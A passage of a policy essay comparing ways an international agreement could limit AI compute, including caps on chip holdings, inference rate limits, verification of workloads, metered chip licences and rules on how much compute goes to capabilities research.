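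Aguirre's limit for a single system is about 100,000 H100s at peak speed, which is the example state's whole fleet. That state could run all its chips as one system and still comply. A state with a million H100s could run ten such systems at the same time.

| Fleet in H100-equivalents | Systems at 10^20 FLOP/s each | Systems at 10^19 FLOP/s each | Copies in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 10 | 2 million |
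| 1 million | 10 | 100 | 20 million |
| 10 million | 100 | 1,000 | 200 million |

If each system's speed limit becomes ten times stricter, a state can divide its chips among ten times as many systems and run as many copies of a model as before. Limiting the total number of copies requires a limit on the state's total chips.

What counts as one system depends on a definition in Aguirre's appendix. For any output of an AI model, he traces all the computation that could have changed it. This includes the model's own training, the preparation of its data, and the work of any other AI model whose output went in. The trail stops where a human made a significant change to the input. The rate is the amount of computation this adds between one output and the next, divided by the time between them:

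inference rate = (computation behind the next output − computation behind the last one) ÷ time between them

A single copy in the example uses 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a twenty-millionth of the limit. If 2 million copies work on unrelated tasks, nothing one copy computes can change what another writes, so each counts as a separate, legal system. Aguirre also gives a rougher rule, under which the rate is about the speed of the whole cluster doing the inference. That rule puts the example fleet exactly at the limit.

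The definition is stricter for copies that work together, because the computation behind any result a copy reads from another counts towards its own output. A million copies that pool their findings could therefore count as one very fast system, so the definition might cover the arrangement a state would want for automated research. But the state could perhaps keep groups of copies legally separate by having a few hundred staff edit the reports that the groups send each other. To check, inspectors would have to know which copy had read what, so they would again be examining the work instead of counting chips.

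Aguirre would enforce the limit partly through hardware, for instance with chips that connect only to an approved list of other chips. That would hinder training, but copies that exchange text need far less bandwidth than training does. The example fleet's whole output is 100 million tokens per second, which at about four bytes per token is 3.2 gigabits per second. One of the tests Scher and colleagues use for whether chips form a single cluster is whether the bandwidth between hosts exceeds 25 gigabits per second. Two clusters could read everything the other one wrote and stay far below that. (Their definition also covers chips that someone has networked to do a job together, but an inspector would have to recognise the job.)

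The effect of a rate cap also depends on whether it counts the chips' peak speed or the operations they actually perform. At 10% utilisation, a million H100s perform about 10^20 FLOP/s, and if the cap counts only operations performed, the state could run all of them as a single legal system.

Aguirre's caps still serve his purpose of preventing runaway superintelligence, because they limit how much computation can go into one line of thought. His total cap of 10^27 FLOP covers all the computation behind an output, including the system's own earlier outputs, so a system that kept building on its own work at full speed would reach the cap in 116 days unless people stepped in. That seems a useful limit on a single runaway system, but it would hardly constrain a state that runs a great many ordinary copies.

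### Limiting the supply of chips

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that governments cap the number of high-performance chips that factories make, divide this quota among manufacturers, and license any output above a threshold. They take the idea partly from the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs according to expected legitimate need. Another model is OPEC, the oil producers' group, which is less encouraging because its members have often pumped more than they agreed. Chipmakers would log every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, which inspectors would compare with factory output and shipping records.

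A production cap limits the flow of chips. In the long run, that also limits the stock:

world stock = yearly production × working life of a chip

If factories made 2 million H100-equivalents a year and each chip lasted five years, the world's stock would settle at 10 million, which is less than it has today. But the stock would take years to fall that far, and in the meantime a state could keep running all the model copies it runs now. This calculation also gives only the world's total, and one state could buy most of those chips.

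Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a measure that would help with the second problem, though for another reason. Their export controls would give each buyer a quota. The combined quotas of the buyers in one state, with the chips it makes for itself included, would be close to a holdings cap. The quotas would need a registry, which the paper describes. Each chip would get a cryptographic identifier at the factory, and a central database would record every change of owner and location. Customs officers could then seize unregistered chips. For a state that makes its own chips, the factory inspectors would matter more than customs.

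Aguirre describes another tool that could be used to cap total computing power. Chips would need a licence to run a certain amount of computation and would stop when it ran out, unless a "governor" renewed it. Renewal could require signatures from several governors, such as rival states. Aguirre wants this so that a regulator can switch off a dangerous model, but giving each state a yearly budget of licences would also cap its inference directly in FLOP, without anyone having to see its data or models. The main weakness is that a state that broke the lock could use all its spare chips at once, whereas under a cap on chip holdings it would first have to get them.

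### What a holdings cap would have to define

The first choice in setting a cap is the unit. Scher and colleagues faced a smaller version of this choice when they defined the group of sixteen H100s that needs no monitoring. They give its computing power as 15,824 trillion operations per second, or as a total processing performance of 253,184, which is the same speed multiplied by 16, the number of bits in each number. They also limit memory, and a group that exceeds either the computing limit or the memory limit needs monitoring.

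If a limit is set in plain FLOP/s, two states could disagree by a factor of four about the same building, because one could count 4-bit operations and the other 16-bit. Multiplying FLOP/s by the number of bits gives total processing performance, which is the same at either precision. Aguirre, for example, writes that 10^18 FLOP/s takes about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of the newer B200s. At 16-bit precision, a B200 is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100, so it should take about 400 B200s. He seems to have used 4-bit arithmetic for the B200 and 16-bit for the H100.

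16-bit speed still doesn't measure how many copies of a model a chip can run. By NVIDIA's figures for agents, a fleet of GB300s runs sixteen times as many copies as a fleet of H200s with the same 16-bit speed. Counting memory would make this worse. A fleet of 100,000 H200s has about 14 petabytes of memory, while the 40,000 GB300s that match its speed have about 11.5, so the more productive GB300 fleet would look smaller. An agreement could instead weight each type of chip by its measured output on a standard set of tasks. That would fit the purpose best, but the parties would argue over the weights with every new chip and every new model, and independent test results already differ from NVIDIA's figures by a factor of two or more.

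The second choice is whether to count chips by host, owner or user. Suppose a state hosts 100,000 chips, of which a foreign cloud company owns 60,000 and rents them to customers elsewhere. The state's own agencies rent another 50,000 in a neighbouring country. The state has 100,000 chips if the agreement counts by host, 40,000 if it counts by owner, and 90,000 if it counts by user.

Counting computing power by the country that hosts the chips is the easiest method to inspect, and it applies the limit to the government that could seize the chips in a crisis. Aguirre describes a way to check a chip's location remotely, in which a station sends the chip a signed message and times the reply. Because nothing travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. But counting by host gives very uneven totals. CFG's *special compute zones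 submission*, a think tank's paper for the European Commission, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States hosts almost 75% of the world's AI computing power and the EU about 5%. Much of the American share serves customers abroad. If every region had the same cap, American companies would have to move chips overseas, which conflicts with Barnett's advice to keep chips in a few large data centres and give small buyers access through the cloud.

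Counting by user comes closest to the cap's purpose, since the user gets the copies of the model, but it's also the hardest to check. The rules that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose for cloud companies would help, because providers would have to verify the identity of large customers and log their use. But a state could still rent through front companies or from a provider it controls. I think the workable rule is to count by host and also limit what a state's government and companies may rent abroad, even though that means checking two things.

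The third choice is how to deal with progress. At the growth rates Li reports, the same amount of computing power ran about 1.8 times as many agents after a year. If that continued, a state capped at 100,000 H100-equivalents would go from 2 million copies to 11 million in three years. To keep it at 2 million, the agreement would have to lower the cap to about 18,000.

A capped state would probably improve more slowly than that, because it could get better chips only by scrapping old ones, while the world's stock of chips is growing so fast that most of it is new. The capped state would still get the gain eventually.

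Better software also increases what each copy can do. Leahy and Alfour cite the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says the language model GPT-2 may originally have cost about $43,000 to train and an equivalent now costs about $73.

Aguirre would let an international agency lower his limits as algorithms improve, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts revise theirs regularly, using tests of what models can do with less computation. Lowering a training threshold is much easier than lowering a cap on a state's total computing power, because a lower threshold only rules out future runs, while a lower cap means switching off chips the state has already paid for.

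How low the cap has to be depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many past improvements in AI methods researchers could still have developed under a cap on total operations or on hardware. The caps that might slow progress were 10 to 100 times lower than what frontier models used in 2025. If a frontier run takes 100,000 GPUs, that means a cap of 1,000 to 10,000 GPUs for developing one technique. The paper also concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow this kind of research in rival states, which probably have enough hardware.

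A cap on a state's total chips is tighter than a cap on each project, because all the state's projects must share those chips. But a state with 100,000 H100-equivalents could still run ten to a hundred projects of that size at once. So a holdings cap that large states might accept would limit mass inference but let most ordinary experiments by human researchers continue.

### Finding the chips nobody declared

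Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of enforcing an agreement into three problems: stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, making sure that new chips go into monitored facilities, and finding chips that are already hidden. A holdings cap makes the first problem much smaller, since it doesn't matter what the declared chips are doing. The other two remain, and they think existing proposals have neglected them.

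Supporters of a cap think that tracking new chips is feasible because the industry is so concentrated, and that if tracking failed, governments could halt production at the few factories involved. They expect hidden chips to be the first problem to become unmanageable as facilities get smaller. A large data centre is detectable mainly because of its cooling equipment.

| Size of site | Power | What someone can see from outside |
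|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 H100-equivalents | about 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Satellite images are reliable for finding data centres only above about 10 MW. That figure rests on a single study, in which a program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. The largest of those four drew 3.2 MW, so the study gives little evidence about sites of 5 or 8 MW. Intelligence agencies may also be better at finding data centres than public researchers. But the detection limit is in megawatts, and chips do more work per watt with each generation, so a data centre that satellites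 miss will hold more and more computing power.

Electricity records could help find hidden sites, but only if the local utility cooperates. A 10 MW site that runs day and night also looks a lot like a cryptocurrency mine or a factory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out that a state trying to hide its chips has concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the upper end would be hard to hide.

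Using sales records, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips it counts to the companies that own them. Most of the other 4.5 million or so aren't deliberately hidden. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China, and the other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the remainder is traceable and that around a million chips are truly unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, however. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the chips, though it looked only at large sites.

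How much hidden chips matter depends on what the agreement limits. Suppose the example state declares 100,000 H100-equivalents and hides 5,000 more. Under a cap on chip holdings, it has cheated by 5% and can run 2.1 million copies instead of 2 million. No rival would lose a war or an economic race because of that difference. If the agreement instead bans one dangerous model, the same 5,000 chips would run 100,000 copies of it, when the agreement was meant to allow none.

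A holdings cap can therefore tolerate a margin of error that a ban can't, but the cap should be high enough that the margin isn't too large relative to it. If one state held most of the million unaccounted chips, it would have about ten times its allowance under a cap of 100,000. Under a cap of 5 million, the same chips would add about a fifth to its allowance.

To cheat on that scale, a state would probably need many sites, each with builders, suppliers and staff who might talk. If each site had an independent 10% risk of discovery, a state with twenty sites would have an 88% chance of at least one being found. Inspectors would also learn from a discovery what to look for elsewhere.

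If the tracking of new chips works, inspectors have to find hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. The danger is greatest just before then. Barnett warns that states expecting a prohibition may stockpile chips, and a cap on holdings would give them the same incentive. Negotiators could reduce that incentive by estimating each state's stock from sales records that predate the talks, and by asking states to explain any chips that have since gone missing. This wouldn't help much with smuggled chips, which often leave no formal records.

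### Hospitals and attackers

A cap on total computing power treats every use alike, which is the objection I find hardest to answer. A chip used to read hospital scans counts as much as one used to look for flaws in another country's power grid. Leahy and Alfour describe computing power as dual-use, important to science and the economy as well as to armies, and think that a country that gives it up loses something in all three areas.

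A cap also lets the state decide what to cut. Suppose an agreement halves the example state's fleet, so that it can run 1 million copies instead of 2 million. If its government uses 20,000 copies for attacks on other countries, their share of the total rises from 1% to 2%. A government that thinks those attacks are important will keep them and cut other uses, which may well include hospitals.

The cap works better against harms that need most of a country's chips. A state that wants copies to do the work of millions of people can't hide that work in 2% of its chips. Which harms need that many chips and which need only a few thousand copies is partly an empirical question. To prevent the smaller harms by making 20,000 copies impossible, the cap would have to be below 1,000 H100-equivalents, and then the state could hardly use AI for anything else.

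## The view that use should be controlled, not quantity

To address the problem of hospitals and attackers, supporters of use rules suggest that an agreement could forbid certain kinds of work and let a state keep as many chips as it likes for everything else. Some want to enforce a cap on training runs without shutting down ordinary AI services, while others want companies to use less of their computing power to make AI more capable and more of it to serve customers. Both goals require inspectors to find out what chips are doing, which a cap on chip holdings does not.

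Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide that task into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm.

| Claim | Holdings cap | Use rule |
|---|---|---|
| The state has no large hidden clusters | needed | needed |
| Its declared clusters do no undeclared work | not needed | needed |
| It describes its declared work truthfully | not needed | needed |
| The work, as described, is allowed | not needed | needed |

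A state that wants to cheat will choose the kind of violation least likely to be caught, so a regime is only about as strong as its weakest check. If three checks each catch the violations they cover 95% of the time and a fourth does so 40% of the time, the regime will catch that state about 40% of the time.

The framework covers only large-scale use, which Baker and colleagues loosely define as thousands of chips. In the example state, 1,000 H100-equivalents run 20,000 copies of a permitted model, so uses too small to be covered could still involve tens of thousands of copies.

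### Telling training from inference

The checks closest to readiness ask the coarsest question, which is whether chips are training a model or running one.

When thousands of chips train one model, groups of them process different batches of data and then share their gradients, which are the corrections to the model's weights calculated from each batch. Gradients are roughly as large as the model. Groups of chips that serve users don't need to share anything that large, since each group receives prompts and sends back text. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would use this difference by dividing a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods.

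Running a model takes far less bandwidth than training one. By the example's figures, a pod of 128 H100-equivalents generates about 128,000 tokens a second. Even with long prompts, its traffic is roughly 40 megabits per second, less than many home internet connections can carry. At that rate, sending one set of gradients for a model the size of Kimi K2.6 (at least 500 gigabytes) would take more than a day, and a training run needs thousands of such exchanges.

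Scher and Thiergart rate pods as highly feasible and expect them to take less than a year, because they need only networking equipment, cameras and physical inspections. Inspectors never see any code. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* has since reported experiments on AI accelerators in which bandwidth limits separated training from inference. The company Amodo has built a prototype that applies such limits to each tray of chips.

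The limits would also interfere with image and video services, which move far more data than text services do. Methods for training over slow connections keep improving and could eventually make the limits ineffective. A single pod can also train models on its own. At 40% of peak speed, 128 H100s perform 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months, so limits on pods of that size would block runs of 10^25 FLOP and above but wouldn't enforce MIRI's cap without other checks.

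Power draw is a second signal. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current of one NVIDIA H200 ten million times a second while it ran 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI programs. Using 930 five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. They then tested four ways of making training look like inference. A detector hardened against other disguises, but not the one being tested, caught at least 99% of the training in three of the four cases.

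*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) attempts the same task with readings the chips already report, using more than 1,400 labelled records. This adds less overhead, but Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator can falsify these readings, whereas an outside probe doesn't depend on the operator's honesty.

Measuring the power of a whole data centre works less well. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested five workloads that were not training, and all five were classified as training. A power meter records only the pattern of power use, and other programs can produce the same pattern. These false alarms would matter in a treaty because a state that was training could claim that its case was also a false alarm.

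Scher and Thiergart suggest making the signal more reliable by giving inspectors brief access to the code. An inspector would confirm that a data centre is running an approved service, record its power draw and network traffic, and afterwards check only that the readings still match. They think this could be ready within two years. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) explores a related approach that checks a chip's declared work against the current it draws.

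Baker and colleagues still count workload classification as only a supplement, because the information is too coarse to establish any of the four claims in full. It hardly helps against the harms of mass inference, since even a perfect detector of training would leave the example state with all 2 million copies. Chips built only for inference, which Scher and Thiergart think could take one to four years to develop, would not reduce the number of copies either, and might run more of them for the same money.

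### Re-running a sample of the work

To learn more than the category, inspectors need the operator's own records and a way to test whether they are true. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, has designed a system for two sides that don't trust each other. In outline:

1. Taps on the network capture evidence of the work that the chips did, and the operator commits to a record that it can't change later.
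2. The operator declares which model, inputs and settings produced each output.
3. Inspectors choose a random sample of the declared work.
4. Computers supplied by both sides repeat the sampled work, and the two sides compare the results under controlled conditions.
5. A separate calculation checks whether the declared work accounts for what the chips could have done in that time.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device for the first step. The device would sit on the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, so inspectors wouldn't have to attach anything to individual chips.

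Sampling is surprisingly cheap. If a share f of the records is false and inspectors re-run n of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the records are false, inspectors who sample 300 have a 95% chance of drawing at least one false record. If only 0.01% are false, which in the example state would be the work of 200 copies, they need 30,000 samples for the same chance. The example fleet writes 30,000 answers in 0.3 seconds if they average 1,000 tokens each.

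Comparing an operator's answers with a re-run used to be a problem, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next and even an honest operator's answers might not match. *DiFR* (2025) deals with this statistically. The verifier runs the declared model over each prompt and answer, scores how well every token fits, and compares the scores with the range produced by machines running the declared setup. Scores outside that range suggest a different model, number format or settings. MIRI's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) removes more of the uncertainty by showing that software can predict and reproduce the chips' rounding exactly.

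Work that never enters the records is harder to catch. Baker and colleagues would look for signs such as declared jobs that run unnecessarily slowly or chips that use more power than those jobs need. But honest operators also use more computation than a job strictly requires. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because they recomputed some values to save memory.

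Inference probably makes this even harder. Long prompts sharply lower a fleet's utilisation, so without good records of both, an inspector can't tell whether a mostly idle chip has spare capacity or is processing long prompts. Baker and colleagues conclude that checks from outside the chip are suitable when a small fraction of undeclared use isn't a major concern.

Estimates of readiness vary by part of the system. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that operators could start keeping the records within a year, but that re-running samples would take one to five years to develop. Individual components have advanced since then, but in 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, still judged that none of the verification technologies was mature. It says that, by an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on them. Another difficulty is deciding how much to keep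 secret about the methods. Publishing a design lets both sides test it, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that it can also help people evade it.

Access for inspectors can substitute for monitoring technology. Inspectors who read the code, for example, don't need a probe on the power cable. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes close to ready. These methods work better when a violation involves more people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed more than 1,200 to Gemini, but a programme in which AI systems did most of the work would have far fewer people who could reveal a violation.

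### Approved models and approved purposes

Inspectors could enforce a list of approved models by re-running computations, since this shows which model produced an answer. Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter version in which an international authority certifies specific software, such as the code for running Llama 70B on one type of server, and the chips run nothing else.

This is the check that the run-cap view needs most. Barnett would let states run existing models because he considers them safe, and a list would show whether those are the models they run. It would reveal whether a state had secretly trained or stolen a more dangerous model. But it would not limit how many copies of a listed model a state could run.

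A list of forbidden purposes would go further. Cankaya says his system could also confirm that models do no blacklisted work, but a person or a program would then have to judge what the work is. Scher and Thiergart suggest running small classifiers beside the model to flag forbidden requests, and they expect the classifiers to take one or two years to develop. The Institute for Progress describes AI inspectors that would read a state's sensitive records, report only whether the state had broken the agreement, and then have their memory wiped. An article in Lawfare explains how cryptography could serve the same purpose by letting a state run an agreed program on its private data and prove to its rival that the result was genuine, without showing the data.

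If all of that worked, a purpose rule could help limit automated research, because research on AI leaves fairly recognisable traces, such as training code, experiments and datasets. The rule would be much weaker for cyber operations. A defender fixing a program and an attacker trying to break into it can both ask a model to find its flaws, and it may not be clear from the request which of them is asking. The state would also have to record its intelligence agencies' work in a log that a rival could sample, which few governments seem likely to accept.

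Inspectors would find no violations if a state became economically dominant by running many copies of a permitted model. The copies would be writing software, designing machines and answering customers' questions, which any list of allowed uses would include, and the worry is only about how much of this work they do.

### Chips that need a renewable licence

Licensed chips enforce limits directly, because they stop working unless an outside authority renews their permission. Aguirre, in *How to not build AGI* (2025), mentions licences measured in time, FLOP or possibly tokens. Scher and Thiergart would make licences conditional on how the chips are used. The authority could renew a licence only if snapshots of the chip's memory match the declared records, or it could approve each job separately.

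Metering would reach all three harms, because it limits inference whatever the inference is for. The example state's 2 million copies write about 260 trillion tokens a month, and an authority that licensed half of that would halve the state's inference. A meter is therefore really another limit on quantity, applied to the flow of work instead of the stock of chips. It has one clear advantage over a holdings cap in FLOP/s. The state would gain no extra copies by replacing its old chips with better ones, since the budget would still be in tokens. (Better models would still do more with each token.)

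A licence would also bind a state acting for itself, provided that the state could not remove the lock or sign its own renewals.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the main proposals for hardware-level governance depend on mechanisms, such as on-chip metering, that do not yet exist "at governance grade". Scher and Thiergart think a secure processor that sits next to an existing chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it, could be designed and tested in under two years. Building security into the AI chips themselves would take perhaps three to five years.

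Baker and colleagues are more doubtful about the second option. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in its own and AMD's security features in 2024, and a state needs only one serious flaw to exploit. Features inside a chip can't be added later, so old chips might need replacing. At $30,000 each, replacing 100,000 H100s would cost the example state $3 billion, and replacing 4 million would cost $120 billion.

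A state that buys its chips would have to trust that the lock contained no means of spying or sabotage. A state that makes its own would have to prove to others that it had built the lock in. Baker and colleagues list checking a finished chip against its published design among the unsolved problems.

### Companies that can refuse customers

Much AI use already passes through companies that could control it. A cloud provider knows who rents its chips and how many they rent, and a developer that keeps its weights secret sees every request to its model. Either can check a customer's identity, slow an account down or close it.

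Customers may try to stay under a reporting threshold by splitting or modifying their workloads. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, and they think providers could probably detect it with the information they realistically have. Control by providers therefore seems promising against criminal groups, companies and states with few chips of their own, and it could limit all three harms from those users.

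Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring all use of a model requires knowing about every running copy and keeping each one under the intended oversight. They think the best way to do both is to keep the weights in a few guarded places, and they estimated in 2024 that securing these places against insiders as well as outsiders would take one to five years. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, however, concludes that operators could build data centres today that protect weights with strict partitions and one-way data connections. These would use proven technology but have limited connectivity and fixed software.

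Open-weight models meet neither condition. Once the example state has downloaded Kimi K2.6, which takes under seven minutes on a 10-gigabit connection, it can run the model on its own chips, where no provider can refuse it service and no developer can see its requests.

Domestic law doesn't fix this, since a state can exempt its own ministries from any identity checks it imposes on cloud companies.

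States can also escape control over closed models by stealing the weights or compelling a company on their territory to hand them over. But closed models still give the countries that host their developers leverage over other states, because a state that wants a model better than the best open one has to rent access, which the provider can cut off. This leverage depends on how far closed models are ahead of open ones, and it doesn't constrain the states where the leading developers are based.

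Once a model's weights are open, its use can be controlled only through the chips that run it. Scher and Thiergart think restricting nearly all AI chips might work if the model needs, say, more than 64 of the most advanced ones to run, but they consider it infeasible if the model runs on consumer hardware.

### Limiting the share spent on better AI

Allocation rules limit the share of computation spent on making AI more capable. Interest in them grew after July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development.

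Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published on 17 November, propose a method with four steps.

First, a company logs all its chip use in GPU-hours, along with the user, chip type and time. Other details depend on the type of work. An entry for customer inference records whether the output feeds into training, and an entry for the company's own inference lists any AI research jobs that the inference launched. Listing these jobs would let an auditor trace research done by copies of a model.

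Second, the company converts the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents and sorts the work into capabilities and non-capabilities, partly with AI classifiers and partly by hand. Capabilities work includes anything that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. It covers experiments on algorithms and data, training, data generation, and internal inference that supports any of these. This definition would count training data that a finished model writes before a run, which the run cap in MIRI's draft arguably misses.

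Third, the company publishes the shares, for instance every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects. The projects are picked at random, with probability proportional to the computation they use. Fourth, an outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In their illustration, a company with no pacing uses 66% of its computation for capabilities research (apparently 64% directly, plus 2% for customer inference that it trains on) and 19% to serve customers. The rest goes to safeguards, other research and idle chips. With pacing, capabilities research falls to 20% and customers get 51%.

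If 5% of the supposedly harmless work is really capabilities research, the audit's random sample of 30 descriptions has a 79% chance of including some of it. Readers would still have to recognise it, and Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is difficult.

They don't consider the basic method robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to get around it. Their main concerns are computing power missing from a company's own records and capabilities work recorded under another category, and they think both can happen without outright deception. They argue that additional checks could keep the error at about 6% even under significant pressure.

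If that means 6% of all computation, the true figure for a company that reported 20% could be 26%. This would still be a large cut from 66%, so the rule could work despite the error. But 6% of the example state's fleet is 6,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run 120,000 copies, which would be far too many if the aim were to prevent attacks.

The larger weakness for an international agreement is that an allocation rule limits research to a share of the fleet, so the amount of computation allowed for research grows with the fleet. If the company's fleet grew as fast as the world's AI computing power, 20% of it would equal 66% of the original fleet after about 15 months. The rule would still hold research to less than a third of what the same fleet could otherwise do. But to keep research computation constant, negotiators would have to keep lowering the share or also cap the number of chips.

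Other allocation proposals differ mainly in how they deal with classifying computation. Under AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, companies would spend at least 70% of their computation on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would check that companies published nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so they wouldn't have to tell safety research from capabilities research, which AI Futures Project expects to be very difficult. A company that used the safety share for capabilities research would be paying for work that benefited its competitors.

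That approach works less well between states. A government might accept helping its rivals if the published research also helped its own companies catch up. A state could also read what others published and publish little itself, unless foreign auditors checked.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues make the reallocation conditional. Governments and companies would agree in advance on thresholds at which automated research becomes severely risky. If research crossed one, companies would get incentives to move computing power and staff from the riskiest research into safety and resilience, or into inference and new applications. They don't claim that the move is justified now, and they give no percentages. One of their criteria is that policy should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.

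| Proposal | Capabilities research | Inference for customers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and Larsen, illustration | 66% falls to 20% | 19% rises to 51% | When a slowdown starts |
| AI Futures Project | at most 5% | at least 70% | Suggested figures, which regulators would adjust |
| Fist and colleagues | falls, no figure | rises, no figure | Only after research crosses a risk threshold |

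All of these proposals would increase inference. If the example state's fleet followed Dean and Larsen's illustration, the number of copies serving customers would rise from about 380,000 to about a million. Dean and Larsen intend this increase, because revenue from customers makes the slowdown affordable, but an agreement between states would need to define who counts as a customer. If a military cyber command counts, a state could move chips from research to cyberattacks and report the change as compliance.

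The rules are also designed for companies. Dean and Larsen want disclosures to go through channels that punish false statements, first the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later financial reports, partly because directors who could be liable would check the figures carefully. A government laboratory has no shareholders, and any prosecution would come from its own government. The Institute for Progress thinks a state could enforce limits on its own companies today through the threat of legal action alone, but that a reliable agreement between governments would for now probably need intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections.

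Others think such inspections are practical. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work on site alongside a company's staff, question them, and use AI agents to search its data for violations. Foreign inspectors with that access could apply an allocation rule to a state's own laboratories, but they would be limited by how much the government was willing to show them.

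### Which rules could replace a holdings cap

| Lever | What it could limit | Does it bind a state on its own chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting training | Large training runs | Yes, with inspectors or sensors on site |
| Approved-model checks | Use of models outside the agreement | Yes, if the state lets others re-run samples |
| Metered licences | All inference, up to the budget | Yes, if it can't remove the lock |
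| Control by providers | Private users, and states that rent | No |
| Allocation rules | The share spent on AI research | Only with foreign auditors |

For automated research, an allocation rule with foreign auditors could replace a holdings cap, and may well be better. Because it targets the research directly, it can tolerate an error of several per cent, and it lets a state keep its hospitals running. The share allowed for research would have to fall as fleets grow, and the rule would require either inspectors with deep access or several more years of work on verification.

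Metered licences could replace a cap on holdings for every harm, but they would also ration inference. They could spare hospitals no better than a cap does unless the authority also judged what each job was for. Detecting training and approving models would help enforce a cap on training runs, and both would supplement a cap on holdings. Control by providers is another supplement, and it reaches people whom a limit on states would miss.

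Use rules do no better than a holdings cap against state cyber operations, because an attack by 20,000 copies of a model would fall within the expected error of the best audits. If anything, an allocation rule would make economic dominance easier by moving chips into the work that produces it. An agreement meant to prevent dominance would have to limit total inference, through either chips or licences.

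## The view that inference should stay uncapped, and the question of economic dominance

If economic dominance is unlikely, limiting total inference sacrifices a lot to prevent it. Some people think states shouldn't limit total inference at all. They see inference as the stage at which AI becomes useful, and they expect any state that limits it to lose ground to one that doesn't.

### What a cap would cost

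A trained model's benefits come from inference, when copies of it run to translate documents, read scans or write software. Omaar, in *US AI Policy Is Stuck in Training Mode*, a 2025 article for the Center for Data Innovation think tank, complains that American policy on energy, data centres and exports concentrates on developing models and neglects running them. Users need data centres nearby for fast and reliable service, so Omaar calls building trusted American ones abroad a "strategic imperative". One example is Kenya, where Microsoft is building data centres and China is investing heavily in digital infrastructure.

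Omaar doesn't discuss treaties, and uses the same premise to argue for tighter controls on rivals. Nvidia's H20 chip complied with US export rules but outperformed the H100 on some inference work, and Omaar wants export policy to account for that. A government that accepts this reasoning will want to run more inference itself and limit how much its competitors can run.

A cap would also constrain use immediately, because computing power is already scarce. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the hourly price of a GPU had risen about 30% that year, and the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If that pace continued, after one year a state that froze its holdings would have a third of the capacity it could have had, and after two years it would have a ninth.

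A cap need not take away the most useful chips first. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that Meta used about half of its AI chips for recommender systems, which choose the posts and adverts people see. The five frontier developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's total. A mild cap could therefore reduce computing for adverts before computing for medicine, if governments chose that order. A cap that stayed fixed for several years would limit valuable uses too.

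Opponents of a cap add that it would bind defenders as well as attackers. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a column in Hindustan Times, calls it crucial that American cyber defenders get the latest AI tools before hackers do. Whether extra inference helps defenders more than attackers is a separate question.

### The fear of falling behind

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI. President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate AI. Trump conceded that some regulation was needed but gave no specifics, according to Associated Press'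 *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). In November he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports.

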